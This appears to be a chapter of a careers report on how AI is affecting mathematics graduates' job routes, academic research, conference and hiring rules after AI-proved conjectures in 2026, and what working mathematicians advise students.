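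## Mathematics graduates

Mathematics graduates enter a wider range of occupations than computer science graduates, who usually go into software. Some also go into software, while others go into data analysis, finance, insurance or teaching, and a minority take a doctorate and try for a career in research. There is much less evidence on how they fare than on how programmers do. Payroll records sort people by job rather than degree, so a mathematics graduate who writes software counts as a developer and one who prices car insurance counts as an actuary.

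Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, say that mathematics PhDs who leave academia have historically had excellent job prospects. They give no figures, and both work at MIT, whose graduates probably do better than most. Computing students also had excellent prospects until 2022.

### The main routes

The table puts together what the evidence on occupations implies for each route.

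| Route | Exposure to AI | Jobs for beginners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Among the highest | Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen since 2022 |
| Data analysis | High | Fewer entry-level openings, according to the Burning Glass Institute |
| Finance | High for most office jobs | Some financial analyst hiring has shifted from juniors to experienced people |
| Insurance | Probably high for the calculations | Little separate evidence |
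| School teaching | Middling | Employment of young people in jobs with similar exposure has grown |
| University research | Rising fast since summer 2026 | Most young mathematicians expect permanent posts to be harder to get |

The insurance row is a judgement. Actuaries estimate what an insurer will have to pay in claims. AI can do much of the arithmetic, but a qualified person usually has to take responsibility for the result. Qualifying takes years of supervised exams, which may help beginners, because a pass is evidence of knowledge that an applicant can't fake with a chatbot.

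The New York Fed's table by major is a weaker guide to mathematics than to computer science. It leaves out anyone still in school, and its pay figure covers only full-time workers with no degree beyond a bachelor's. Suppose four of ten mathematics graduates are studying for doctorates, two have finished a master's and work at banks, and four went straight into jobs. The unemployment rate covers six of them and the pay figure covers four. Mathematics is also a much smaller major, so a student can learn very little from a difference of a point or two between the two majors in any one year.

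The findings about programmers apply directly to mathematics graduates who become programmers, since they compete for the same jobs, often with less coding experience. The broader explanation, that AI is strongest in written-down knowledge, probably applies to other mathematics graduates too, because a mathematics degree consists largely of definitions, theorems and proofs that anyone can look up. But the size of the fall in junior hiring at companies that bought Copilot doesn't apply to other jobs, because it depends on how easily a firm can separate coding tasks from the rest of a job. None of this is much evidence about school teaching.

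Mathematical knowledge goes out of date more slowly than knowledge of particular software products, which is part of the argument for learning fundamentals. This advantage is more useful twenty years into a career than when applying for a first job.

### What AI proved in autumn 2026

The research route looked very different by the end of the year. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a $1 million reward, and a dispute over authorship began at once, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported, but about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project. One manuscript proves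 the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can't efficiently solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that people had yet to understand almost any of the proofs. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The work took about six weeks and produced about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it around 2050.

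### New rules for papers and hiring

A published proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the problem. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote that AI now makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why they matter. For the 2027 conference they limited each author to five papers, ended anonymous submission and made every submission public. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it.

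Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. STOC's instructions allow reviewers to reject even a technically strong paper because of a poor talk, although the organisers say in their explanation of the rules that they are judging mainly the paper.

The limit did not keep submissions down. The previous two conferences each drew about 800, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, but the public list from STOC shows 1,665. If every video ran for 25 minutes, watching them all would take almost 700 hours, and reviewers don't have to watch any. The videos probably do more to deter authors who can't explain their work than to help reviewers choose among the rest. Other conferences are still deciding what to do. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) are asking researchers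 what FOCS, another leading theory conference, should change, and their *FOCS community survey* is open until January.

Hiring committees have the same difficulty, with more at stake for the applicant. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, shares guidelines from a group of theory faculty. They suggest that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for example through a blackboard talk. Under these guidelines, older papers count as better evidence. A postdoc with ten papers from before July can show them all, while a student who started a doctorate this autumn will be able to show only three and will have to explain them.

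Fortnow, a former computer science department chair, thinks it would be reasonable for committees to follow the guidelines, but that candidates could still avoid an honest assessment. He expects that once committees judge candidates by their statements about how they used AI, candidates will word those statements carefully, perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters used to help, but many now seem to be written by AI. Etingof and Gerovitch would remove the reason to mislead by valuing a theorem proved with heavy AI help as highly as one proved without it. They want committees to rely on talks, interviews and long conversations.

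Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that applicants in much of Europe already attach only three papers, and that a fourth adds nothing. Huiberts concedes that the practice is far from universal, since every committee Huiberts has sat on used it but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. Students will probably benefit more from three papers they can defend in detail than from ten they can't.

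None of this creates more jobs. Harvard, where a hiring freeze has been in place, is recruiting for at least five AI-related faculty posts in its science division, two of them in statistics. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the dean used the AI theme to get any new positions at all.

### How young mathematicians see it

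*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) describes a survey by three MIT graduate students of 268 doctoral students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Around 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, and 9% said more likely. Of all respondents, 76% thought a tenured job would be harder to get and 77% felt less motivated to do research. The questionnaire spread from one department, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it, but the answers predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They record how people felt in a bad autumn, and some who expect to leave will stay.

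One respondent worried that a university could give a professor $2,000 of AI use instead of paying a postdoc $40,000 a year. DeepTech reports that about 17% of the 268 respondents were paying $200 a month themselves for the top ChatGPT subscription, in many cases out of student stipends, mostly because they feared falling behind.

### What working mathematicians advise

Mathematicians disagree about whether their profession will still exist for today's students. Two days after OpenAI's September announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that "might not even exist". Quanta Magazine reports that the angry audience wouldn't let him finish a slide. Ono's employer has an interest in that forecast, but events this year have also weakened the optimists' case. In February the Fields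 medallist Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because no language model had produced a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026) quoted him but warned that this could change quickly.

Madore (2026), in *Letter to a worried student*, makes no promises but argues that people have to understand things for themselves, however well computers solve problems. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, goes further and defines mathematics as a human practice. These are good reasons to study mathematics, but a student also needs to know who will pay for it. Etingof and Gerovitch try to answer this by arguing that universities change slowly, that students will still want human teachers, and that donors have endowed many posts for mathematics alone, so a dean can't easily spend the money on something else. This protects existing professorships better than it protects this year's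 doctoral students, who need vacancies.

They advise using the years of training to build skills that would be useful in many different futures, and putting off specialising while still mastering a few subjects properly.

**Choosing problems.** Many senior mathematicians expect that deciding what is worth proving will remain a human job. The Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau thinks this taste in problems will be the hardest ability to replace. Etingof and Gerovitch agree for now but accept that AI may eventually become better at it. Beginners acquire taste by working on problems, and AI now solves many of the problems that suited them. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (March 2026), the Berkeley graduate student seewoo5 expected AI to match many doctoral theses by 2030, a forecast that already looks cautious.

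A student can try a problem on the best available model before spending a year on it. AI still fails often. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Roughly nine in ten produced nothing that OpenAI chose to publish. If the best model fails in October, the next one may still solve the problem in the spring, and a student who is also working on related questions will lose less.

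**Explaining results.** If machines produce proofs that nobody understands, people could build a career on making them readable. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have started writing a guide to the Riemann proof. But more than half of those surveyed said they would leave if explaining proofs became the whole job. Some doubted that any funder would support thousands of young people to do this, and expected AI to take over the explaining as well.

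AI has already begun to explain mathematical results to experts. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, found OpenAI's paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. She asked the company's Astra model what one part of the argument achieved, and it pieced the answer together from all over the paper. A newcomer might not have known which question to ask. Being able to explain a result in person will probably matter in interviews, even if few people can make a living from it.

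Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a proof-checking language such as Lean. For example, to prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, the writer first defines x as even if x = 2k for some whole number k. Given a = 2m and b = 2n, the writer then supplies m + n as the value of k for a + b, and Lean confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). If the writer mistakenly used x = 1 × k in the definition, every whole number would count as even and Lean would still accept the proof. Lean guarantees that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but a person has to make sure the definitions are right.

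In 2024 formalising proofs was still slow enough that one student built a master's thesis on formalising a famous proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions. Now that AI has produced 17 million lines of Lean in six weeks, writing Lean by hand looks like a poor basis for a career, for much the same reason as writing routine code. Reading Lean may stay useful for longer, because somebody has to check that a theorem's formal statement means what mathematicians think it means.

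Etingof and Gerovitch also expect years of work in what they call the "big cleanup", using Lean and AI to find errors and gaps in the existing literature. Funding for it is scarce so far. In October, the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $15 million programme that will pay for checking AI-assisted results, among other things. One commenter on Tao's blog estimated that the whole sum would fund a few dozen two-year postdocs.

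**Applied work.** Etingof and Gerovitch expect AI to widen the uses of mathematics and name AI safety as a promising area for jobs. Jobs building AI systems pay more, but employers advertised far fewer of them to juniors in 2024 than in 2022.

Senior mathematicians can be relaxed about which of these to choose. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) calls AI a "fantastic tool" at this stage of a career, and Baker has used it to prove new theorems and write software. *Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof, 2026), a guide for students from May, suggests using AI "to know more mathematics", which is a better aim for a 22-year-old than producing more papers. A student who follows that advice and also learns statistics and gains a working knowledge of programming can still apply to an insurer or a bank if they can't find a research post.
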